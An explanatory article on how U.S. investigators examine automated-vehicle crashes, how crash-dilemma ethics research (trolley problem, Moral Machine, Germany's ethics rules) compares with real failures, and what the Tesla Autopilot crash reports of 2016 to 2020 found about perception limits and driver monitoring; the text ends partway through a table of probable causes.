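# What investigations of automated vehicle crashes show about where AI safety fails

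## How automated-driving crashes are investigated

Automated vehicles are cars, vans and trucks in which software does part or all of the driving. Carmakers have sold systems that steer and hold speed while a driver supervises since the mid-2010s, and companies such as Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, now run taxis with no driver. Some of these vehicles have crashed, some of the crashes have killed people, and public investigators in the United States have examined a small number of them in detail since 2016. Their files are useful beyond road safety because they can help show what failed when an AI system working among people does harm. The failure might be in the software's perception or prediction, the human supervising it, the limits on where it could run, the company that released it or the regulator that allowed it on the road. Crash files are rare evidence because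 they record, sometimes to a fraction of a second, what an AI system perceived, predicted and did before anyone was harmed.

In the same years, much of the ethical writing about automated vehicles dealt with crash dilemmas, which are hypothetical unavoidable crashes in which the vehicle must choose whom to harm. Critics say this debate drew attention away from safety, and the crash files can help test this claim. The files may also hold lessons for general-purpose AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, though unlike cars, these agents do many kinds of tasks.

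### The driving loop

Many times a second, an automated vehicle detects the objects around it, classifies them, predicts how they will move, plans a response and acts on it, each time using new sensor data. If a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, close to the kerb, with a parked van a little further on, the vehicle's cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect something upright and moving. Software then classifies the object as a cyclist. This label affects the prediction of where the object will be in a few seconds, because a cyclist moves differently from a pedestrian or a signpost. A good prediction here is that the cyclist will swing out to pass the van. The planning software then picks a path and a speed, in this case slowing down and staying behind the cyclist, and the vehicle carries out the plan with its brakes and steering.

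An error at one stage of this chain carries into the next. A wrong label leads to a wrong prediction even when the sensors work perfectly, and if the software wrongly predicts that the cyclist will stop behind the van, the planning software has no basis for slowing the car. "The car didn't see her" is therefore often a poor explanation of a crash. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never accurately classified her or predicted her path, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

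### Levels of automation and the people behind them

Software handles more of the loop in some systems than in others. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, builds on these levels in its crash-reporting rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

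| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, fully engaged |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed in some circumstances | Watches the road throughout, ready to act |
| 3: conditional automation | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
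| 4: high automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | Can be a passenger within those conditions |
| 5: full automation | Does all the driving in all circumstances | Is a passenger |

The most important distinction for the crash record is between Level 2 and Level 3 automation. A Level 2 system, or partial automation, steers and controls speed while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to act. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3 and above, the hardware and software form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within set conditions. Waymo's robotaxis use an ADS.

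An automation level describes the roles a design assigns to the human and the machine, not how well either performs them. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, despite neglecting the job. NHTSA counts the prototype of a future ADS as an ADS even when a person sits ready at the wheel. Uber's car in Tempe therefore counted as an ADS, although its safety depended on a human watching the road, much as it would in a Level 2 car.

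Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A robotaxi's ODD might include the mapped streets of a single city and exclude snow. When an ADS cannot continue because it has left its ODD or something has broken, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state that is usually a stop. At Level 3, a person can still be responsible for this. In *Level of Driving Automation*, the law firm Simmons Wavelength's version of SAE's table of roles, the human user determines "whether and how" to reach that state. If the user does not respond, the car may do no more than stop in its lane. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, even after a complete power failure.

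A safety driver is a person paid to supervise a test vehicle and take over in an emergency. The NTSB calls this person a "vehicle operator", which can be confusing because NHTSA uses "operator" for the company running the vehicles. Driverless fleets rely instead on remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere respond to a vehicle's requests for information or suggest a path but do not drive it.

Anyone who supervises a machine for hours is prone to automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. Improving the software makes this problem harder to solve, because the supervisor gets fewer reminders that watching is necessary. Private cars usually address it with a driver monitoring system, which consists of sensors and alerts meant to detect and correct inattention, such as a camera that tracks the driver's gaze.

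### From crash report to recall

NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021. It issued the third amendment in April 2025, effective June 16, and the reporting requirement lasts three years from the date of issue. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 by May 2026. A company must report a qualifying crash on a public road if partial automation or an automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash began, which includes cases where the car returned control to the driver just before impact.

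How soon a company must report a crash depends on its severity. The company has five calendar days if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if any vehicle in the crash struck a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle was towed away. Less severe ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the company expects more than $1,000 in property damage. If it expects $1,000 or less, it must report the crash only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. Companies don't have to report less severe crashes involving partial automation. A company that fails to report faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

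According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the 2025 revision reduced the reporting burden by dropping a one-day reporting track, the monthly filings from companies with nothing to report, and most duplicate reports of the same crash. It also added the $1,000 threshold, so a crash in which another car gently bumps a robotaxi at a red light may now go unreported. Several commenters wanted NHTSA to collect more data, including near misses and total mileage. NHTSA refused and left the order unchanged, but it plans a rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation.

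These choices limit how the data can be used. NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on partial automation and 5,400 on ADS vehicles, but without miles driven, the two figures cannot show which technology is safer. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it is not meant as a scorecard. Companies may also claim confidentiality for the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and the written narrative, all of which an outsider would want when trying to work out which part failed. Some crashes are never reported, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes NHTSA's data on partial automation as "likely not comprehensive".

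NHTSA can act on a safety defect, meaning a fault that poses an unreasonable risk. The law treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so a flaw in code can be a defect and an over-the-air update can be the repair. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation screens complaints, crash reports and other data, and if it finds a pattern, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the manufacturer a formal request for information. According to older NHTSA training slides, the case then ends in a recall, closes, or moves to an engineering analysis, the detailed technical stage. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the preliminary evaluation and 18 for the engineering analysis. A manufacturer can recall its vehicles at any point without an order. If NHTSA later doubts that the repair worked, it opens a recall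 query, also with a target of eight months.

NHTSA's investigation of Waymo robotaxis around school buses followed this sequence, but without an engineering analysis before the recall. In 2025 the agency opened a preliminary evaluation into robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo filed a recall that December and reported that a software update had already reached every affected vehicle on November 17. But most of the incidents the evaluation identified happened after that date, according to NHTSA's record of the case. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that on November 6, 2026 the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The case also shows a gap in the Standing General Order. If a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there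 is no crash to report, so NHTSA has to learn of the incident some other way.

Companies also commission their own inquiries. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Investigators hired this way can get internal messages and raw vehicle data quickly, but the company chooses and pays them, and usually sets the scope of the inquiry.

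### The NTSB and probable cause

The NTSB investigates individual crashes, but very few of them. It is an independent federal agency, separate from NHTSA, and cannot order recalls or write regulations. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires it to investigate every civil aircraft accident but lets it choose which highway accidents to investigate. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives its yearly caseload as about 1,200 aviation cases and about 60 rail, highway, marine and pipeline cases combined. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) listed two completed investigations of ADS vehicles as of April 2026 (the Tempe crash and a low-speed shuttle collision in Las Vegas in 2017) and two open ones, both involving Waymo vehicles and schoolchildren.

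After the NTSB decides to launch an investigation, investigators usually travel to the scene, then collect records, recorded data and interviews. Under its party system, the agency can bring in outside organisations, including companies, to help establish the facts. This gives it access to engineers who know the product, but it also means working with organisations that have a stake in the findings. Staff then reconstruct the sequence of events and draft a report, which the Board's members adopt at a public meeting in major cases. Other federal agencies may take part in the investigation, but by law they cannot take part in determining probable cause. The NTSB aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. If a report takes longer than two years, the Board must explain the delay to Congress.

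The report ends with recommendations, which the NTSB cannot enforce. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, to respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the Secretary, but the response may be a refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for recommendations that the NTSB marks as urgent. After a refusal, the NTSB can still repeat its recommendations in public.

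Probable cause is the NTSB's formal finding on why a crash happened, and a contributing factor is another condition that the Board judges helped cause it. Neither assigns legal blame, and the law bars using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. In Tempe, the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included weak risk assessment and poor oversight of safety drivers at Uber's test division, which the NTSB traced to the division's inadequate safety culture. Safety culture is the set of shared values and practices that determine how seriously an organisation manages risk. The Board also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It addressed recommendations to Uber's test division, NHTSA,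 Arizona and an association of state motor vehicle administrators, but none to the safety driver.

The NTSB's probable cause and its recommendations can focus on different parties because they serve different purposes. The probable cause explains one past crash, and here the NTSB found that an attentive safety driver would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact. Recommendations are meant to "prevent or mitigate the effects of a similar accident" (*49 C.F.R. § 831.4*). Advising one inattentive driver does little to prevent another crash, because the next driver will be just as prone to complacency. A company can change its staffing and its alerts, and a regulator can require every company to do so.

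The NTSB's 2026 report on two fatal BlueCruise crashes follows the same pattern. It describes drivers who had stopped paying attention to the road, but its new recommendations are addressed to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. Someone who counted only the drivers' failures in these two reports would conclude that the problem was human inattention and overlook the role of companies and regulators, to whom the recommendations are directed.

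## Crash dilemmas become the leading ethical question, 2014 to 2018

Crash dilemmas are adapted from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway tram. Nyholm (2018), in a review of the literature on crash ethics, called the comparison "oft-made". *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) says trolley-style questions have "dominated recent discussion" of the ethics of self-driving cars, but argues that this interest is misplaced.

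### From trams to cars

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared this with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. That also trades one life for five, but most people find it appalling. Foot argued that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and she held that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

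Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this explanation with a case in which a trolley's brakes fail and a bystander can throw a switch to divert it from five people toward one. A bystander who does nothing lets the five die but kills nobody. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, the bystander should not throw the switch, yet Thomson thought it permissible to do so. She also thought that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to give his organs to five patients, and she wanted to know what explains the difference.

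Both philosophers used the tram as the easy case in a comparison, to find out which principles lie behind our moral judgements, not to advise tram drivers. Foot pointed out that in real life the man's death would hardly ever be certain, because he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel, but she put that uncertainty aside for the sake of the argument.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, applied the problem to cars in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2013), an essay for *The Atlantic*. Lin argued that we may forgive a driver who swerves the wrong way in a panic, because the driver had no time to think. Programmers do have time, so a programmed swerve is premeditated and its designers bear more responsibility for the result. In a book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), Lin wrote that programmers and carmakers lack "the sanctuary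 of reasonable instincts". A car also could not always avoid the choice by handing control back to its driver, since a distracted person might need up to 40 seconds to understand the situation.

In one of the chapter's cases, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus that is partly in the car's lane. Thirty people are at risk, including the car's owner. If each has a probability *p* of dying in a collision, the expected number of deaths is 30*p*, whereas driving off the cliff kills one person for certain. A car that minimises expected deaths will drive off the cliff whenever *p* is greater than 1/30. At Lin's assumed odds of one in three, a collision would kill ten people on average. Lin accepted that a driver might make the same sacrifice voluntarily, but was troubled that a car could make it for an owner who had never agreed to it.

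Minimising harm can also be unfair. If a car programmed to minimise harm must hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one who took more care by wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Lin compared this kind of programming to a targeting algorithm.

Lin also expected software errors, poor maintenance and hacking, but left them out of these cases to show that ethical questions would remain even if the technology were perfect.

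### Approving of a car and buying it

Lin asked what a programmer ought to do, while Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked what the public wanted. *Science* published their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, in 2016. The paper reports six online surveys that they ran from June to November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

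| Survey | Respondents | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought this more moral than killing the pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approval for saving one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative | Median likelihood 19 out of 100, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
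| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points between types of programming | Self-sacrificing car: median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for the respondent's own |
| 5 | 376 | Making such sacrifices a legal requirement | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood 21, against 59 without the law |

Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted other people to own them, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect their passengers. Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to opt out of an arrangement that would benefit everyone. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, but respondents disliked the idea of requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers and said it would make them less likely to buy one.

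Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring self-sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevented. If automated cars prevent most crashes, a law that delays their adoption leaves more people in human-driven cars. This conclusion depends on how safe the cars are, which an opinion survey cannot measure. It also assumes that people's stated intentions predict what they will buy, but the respondents in 2015 were imagining a product that no one could yet buy. The researchers warned that public opinion on such a new subject might change.

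### Germany's 20 rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, with a former constitutional court judge as chair. The Ethics Commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out 20 rules, only a few of which deal with crash dilemmas.

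Under the Commission's rules, a vehicle that cannot avoid harm must put human life ahead of animals and property. The Commission decided that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise, or to program in a way that is beyond ethical question. The rules strictly prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit "offsetting" victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

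The Commission reconciled the last two provisions, which look contradictory, by considering what people know when a car is programmed. Nobody knows then who the victims of a crash will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, much like vaccination. Once particular people are in danger, sacrificing one of them to save others treats that person as a mere instrument. On this point the Commission followed a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court on an aviation security law. The Commission's members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, and they recommended further study.

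Another rule says that designers should keep dilemmas from arising in the first place. The Commission suggested better sensors and brakes, defensive driving, and limiting vehicles to traffic environments they can handle, which amounts to a restricted ODD. Other rules deal with matters that would come up repeatedly in crash investigations:

- Regulators should license automated systems only if they promise less harm than human drivers.
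- Manufacturers must keep monitoring and improving vehicles they have already delivered.
- It must be clear at every moment whether the person or the system is in control, and the vehicle should record each handover.
- Highly automated vehicles should almost never need to hand over control abruptly, and in an emergency they must reach a safe condition without human help.

The remaining rules cover topics such as liability, hacking, personal data and driver training. Even the rule on choosing between lives ends with a practical proposal that an independent public agency process the lessons from accidents involving automated vehicles.

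Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the Commission's report helped lead to Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of crash dilemmas was already under way when the Commission first met. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors an automated car about to kill one of two groups. In a typical scenario, the car's brakes have failed. If the car continues, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills the two adults and the boy inside it. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

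*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate each factor's average effect across all the others.

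The researchers measured each preference as a difference in probability. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so when one group had to die, visitors spared the younger group roughly three times out of four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status.

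The public's preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German prohibition on considering age. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash the first time an automated vehicle sacrifices a child in a dilemma, but they did not say that governments should follow that preference.

The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also showed a strong preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing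 humans over pets. Preferences also varied with economic and social conditions. For example, people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

Forty million decisions give a very precise estimate of users' preferences, but people who chose to visit a viral website are not representative of their countries. Only 27% of the users with demographic data were women, and most users were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. As a partial check, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population. The direction and order of the preferences held, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. The researchers still advised policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

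*Nature* received the manuscript on March 2, 2018, about two weeks before the Tempe crash, and published the paper online that October.

### What a crash dilemma takes for granted

A crash dilemma starts after the car has correctly classified the people around it and predicted their paths, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe. Keeling (2019) formally defines a trolley case as one in which the vehicle must choose between two actions and knows the consequences of each. In such a case, each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and the vehicle cannot satisfy all their interests. Four other conditions must also hold for this choice to arise on a real road.

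1. The vehicle has detected everyone and classified them correctly. The Moral Machine's car can tell a child from an adult every time, and some of its scenarios even include doctors and criminals.
2. The vehicle knows what will happen. In the surveys and on the website, each option leads to certain deaths, with no chance that someone jumps clear or survives.
3. The vehicle has enough control to carry out its choice. In the brake-failure scenario, the car cannot stop but can still steer precisely into one group or the other.
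4. No earlier action would have avoided the choice. The story begins when harm is already inevitable, so it doesn't matter whether the car should have slowed down sooner, whether it was suited to that road, or whether a safety driver was watching.

These assumptions rule out failures in perception, prediction, human supervision, the ODD and the company's testing, so the only possible mistake left is the choice of victim.

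The researchers acknowledged much of this. Awad and colleagues called certainty about the characters and their fates "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. Bonnefon and colleagues noted that their scenarios left out uncertainty and said a serious discussion would have to consider expected risk. The Ethics Commission also acknowledged that no vehicle yet had the information the textbook dilemma assumes.

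### The researchers' case for studying dilemmas

Lin responded to the criticism that crash dilemmas are unrealistic by comparing thought experiments to laboratory experiments. Scientists have sent spiders into space to learn how microgravity affects their webs, and the fact that spiders don't live there doesn't invalidate the experiment. In the same way, an imaginary crash can isolate one moral consideration, such as age, from everything else that matters in a real one.

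The researchers also expected dilemmas to be rare. Bonnefon and colleagues argued that even unlikely events will happen once millions of automated vehicles are on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them in any case. Awad and colleagues added that no one knows how often human drivers face such choices, because those who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. Bonnefon and colleagues are right that the software needs a rule, but a simple one, such as always braking in the lane, might be enough.

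Another reason was public reaction. Even an extremely rare dilemma may dominate the news, and if people reject how cars resolve it, they may refuse to use a technology that would save lives overall. In an interview with CNRS News, one of the Moral Machine researchers said the goal was to anticipate public outrage and assess the harm it could do, rather than to persuade lawmakers to adopt the survey's results.

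They also saw dilemmas as extreme versions of ordinary driving decisions. Harm is usually uncertain, but a car still has to divide the risk among the people around it. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room, for example, gets closer to oncoming traffic. Lin made a similar point about braking hard for an animal that runs into the road, which may protect the car's passengers from one collision but expose them to another from behind. These everyday choices involve probabilities, which the surveys and the Moral Machine left out.

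In Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, Lin calls the trolley problem a great teaching tool for engineers with no background in ethics, but warns that its fame and whimsical tone can keep people from considering a wider range of ethical questions.

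## Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, 2016 to 2020

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove under a truck trailer near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. Nothing in the car's records indicates that its software detected the truck, so it did not face a choice like those in the crash dilemmas that the Moral Machine website began presenting to the public a month later. Over the next three years, the NTSB investigated three more Autopilot crashes, at Culver City and Mountain View in California and Delray Beach in Florida. By the last of these investigations, it was listing NHTSA's inaction among the contributing factors.

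### Two crossing trucks in Florida

The Williston car was heading east on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road with a wide grass median and a 65 mph limit, where other traffic can join or cross at junctions and driveways. A truck coming the other way turned left across the car's lanes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the Tesla hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off its roof. The driver's last input had come 1 minute 51 seconds earlier, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph. He did not brake or steer before the crash. Autopilot held the car's speed, and neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated.

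The afternoon was clear, and the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The police cited the truck driver for failing to yield. The NTSB never found out why the Tesla driver wasn't looking. Much of what it did learn came from data that only Tesla's software could read, so investigators depended on the company to explain how its product had behaved.

Just after six in the morning on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling south at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach. A truck leaving a farm's private driveway slowed at the stop sign without stopping and began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records that the car's driver did not brake or take other evasive action. As at Williston, the car went under the trailer and lost its roof, its driver died,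 and the truck driver was unhurt. The car coasted for 1,680 feet after the collision.

Both roads had cross traffic, and Tesla had told owners not to use Autopilot on roads like that. According to the manual for the Williston car, Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, was for "highways and limited-access roads". Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so it should have no cross traffic. Christopher Hart, a Board member who wrote a separate statement on the crash, thought the warning was ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. Another passage in the manual was clearer because it specified entry and exit ramps.

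### Limits in the manual and limits in the software

The Williston car had good information about its location, combining GPS, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs to work out the type of road and the speed limit. The software classed roads as "preferred" or "non-preferred" and capped the cruise speed accordingly. Earlier in the trip the driver had taken State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider, which the software classed as non-preferred, so it held the car to 5 mph over the limit. US-27A has a divider, so the software classed it as preferred and would have allowed 90 mph.

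None of this affected whether the driver could turn Autopilot on. That required a fastened seat belt, enough speed (or a vehicle ahead to follow) and lane markings that the car could detect. The NTSB calls limits like these hard constraints because the car imposes them. It calls the manual's warnings, which work only if the driver obeys them, soft constraints. The rule about ramps was a soft constraint. A car could have a road's classification in its map data and still let the driver turn Autopilot on there, because Tesla had not programmed it to check the classification first.

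The software and the manual also had different road requirements, since the manual called for ramps while the software needed only a central divider. A driver who learned the system's limits by using it would have found that it treated US-27A as one of the better roads for Autopilot.

In September 2016 Tesla updated the software across its fleet so that road type affected how soon the car warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel. Autopilot would still engage on any road with adequate lane markings.

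Written warnings also work only if people read them, and Hart doubted that many owners did. The Culver City driver told investigators that he had received a manual but hadn't read it. He also said that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself, so he knew the most important thing the manual could have told him. In 2017 the NTSB took the Williston driver's habits as evidence that he did not understand the system's limitations. But in its 2026 report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB wrote that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of its partial-automation cases. If the later judgement is right, a better manual would have done little to prevent the crashes, and the case for a hard constraint is stronger.

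### Stationary objects on California freeways

A hard constraint based on road type would not have prevented the two California crashes. Both happened on freeways, the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot, and in both the car hit a stationary object.

On January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City. A fire truck responding to an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway was parked diagonally across the lane ahead, with its lights flashing. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front of the Tesla moved right to go around the truck. The Tesla no longer had a vehicle to follow, so its cruise control accelerated towards 80 mph, the speed the driver had set about five minutes earlier.

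The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that the car first detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, when it was about 20 feet away. A warning sounded, but the emergency braking did not activate, and the car hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. The driver, who reported no injuries, had not braked or steered. He had been having coffee and a bagel, and said he noticed the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck.

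Two months later, on March 23, a Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, at a point where an exit lane splits off to the left. A gore area, a paved wedge that is not a traffic lane, separates the exit from the main lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. Autopilot steered the car into the wedge, where it hit the crash attenuator, a cushioning device at the end of the barrier, at about 71 mph. The driver later died in hospital. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to "system limitations". This was the only one of the four crashes in which Autopilot steered the car out of its lane. In the other three, the car hit something that was already in its lane or crossing it.

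The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reported that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance systems to detect an attenuator, so the driver got no warning. ABC7 News reported that his hands were off the wheel for the last six seconds and that he had a game open on his phone during the drive. The attenuator could not cushion the impact because another car had wrecked it 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it. The NTSB thought the driver would probably have survived if the attenuator had been repaired.

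The radar in cars of this period was good at following the vehicle in front. Radar measures how far away an object is and how quickly that distance is changing. A moving vehicle stands out because its distance changes at a different rate from that of its surroundings. A parked fire truck does not stand out, because the car approaches it at the same speed as every bridge, sign and guard rail. A car that braked for all of them would be undrivable, so engineers commonly discounted stationary radar returns unless a camera confirmed that there was a vehicle in the lane. A truck crossing at right angles produces much the same radar return as a stationary one, because hardly any of its movement is towards or away from the car. The camera software therefore had to recognise the object, but developers had built it mainly to recognise vehicles from behind.

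Tesla designed its emergency braking for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The radar and the camera had to agree before the system would brake, which reduced false alarms but meant that a miss by either sensor was enough to prevent braking. Tesla told the NTSB that a complex or unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent classification. At Culver City there was also very little time, because the vehicle in front had hidden the fire truck until changing lanes, which engineers call a cut-out scenario. Tesla's manual warned about this scenario, especially at speeds over 50 mph. Several other makers' cars did badly when Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, tested how they approached stationary vehicles.

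Crossing traffic was a problem for the whole industry. After the Williston crash, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was designed for vehicles crossing the car's path. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes-Benz responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, having found no defect and no incident in which the Tesla systems had not performed as designed.

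This was accurate but missed the problem, which was that Tesla let people switch on Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, which it could not reliably detect. Checking whether each part met its specification would not reveal that mismatch. In comments on a proposed federal safety framework, NTSB (2021) said that NHTSA had failed to investigate thoroughly how much drivers misused Autopilot, what would foreseeably happen if they kept using it outside its ODD, and whether the driver monitoring worked.

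### Steering torque as a measure of attention

With sensors this limited, safety depended on the driver, and Tesla needed a way to check whether the driver was paying attention. It measured torque, the turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. The weight of a resting hand was enough for the car to detect. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane. Touching the wheel reset the sequence.

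In the Williston car, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds above 45 mph. At lower speeds, it appeared only if the road curved sharply enough. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The car displayed seven messages and sounded six chimes but never reached the louder chime, so the driver's use of Autopilot was acceptable by the monitoring system's criteria.

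The Culver City car had newer software and a similar record. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds out of 29 minutes. In the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, it detected no hands and gave no hands-off warning. Traffic had slowed the car to below 25 mph, and at that speed the software allowed ten minutes with no hands detected before giving a warning.

Shorter waits would have helped, but torque was the wrong thing to measure. The NTSB reasoned that driving is mainly a visual task and that a person can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Torque may also miss a driver who is touching the wheel. The Culver City driver said he had kept a hand on the wheel, with that hand resting on his knee, which doesn't fit the car's record. Either he was mistaken or his touch was too light to register, and investigators cannot tell which from the torque data. He also said that Autopilot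 sometimes disengaged when he held the wheel, which would have given him a reason to hold it loosely.

In its 2017 report on the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers find a better way to sense whether a driver is engaged. Cadillac's 2018 Super Cruise already used an infrared camera to track the driver's head position. A United Nations rule, which the Board expected to take effect in early 2018, would require lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off after a minute.

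### Probable causes

The NTSB found in all four cases that the driver was inattentive and relied too much on automation. Its findings about Tesla and NHTSA changed over time.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston (report 2017) | The truck driver failed to yield; the car's driver was inattentive because he relied too much on automation | Autopilot's design, which let him disengage for long periods and ignore Tesla's guidance, contributed to his overreliance |
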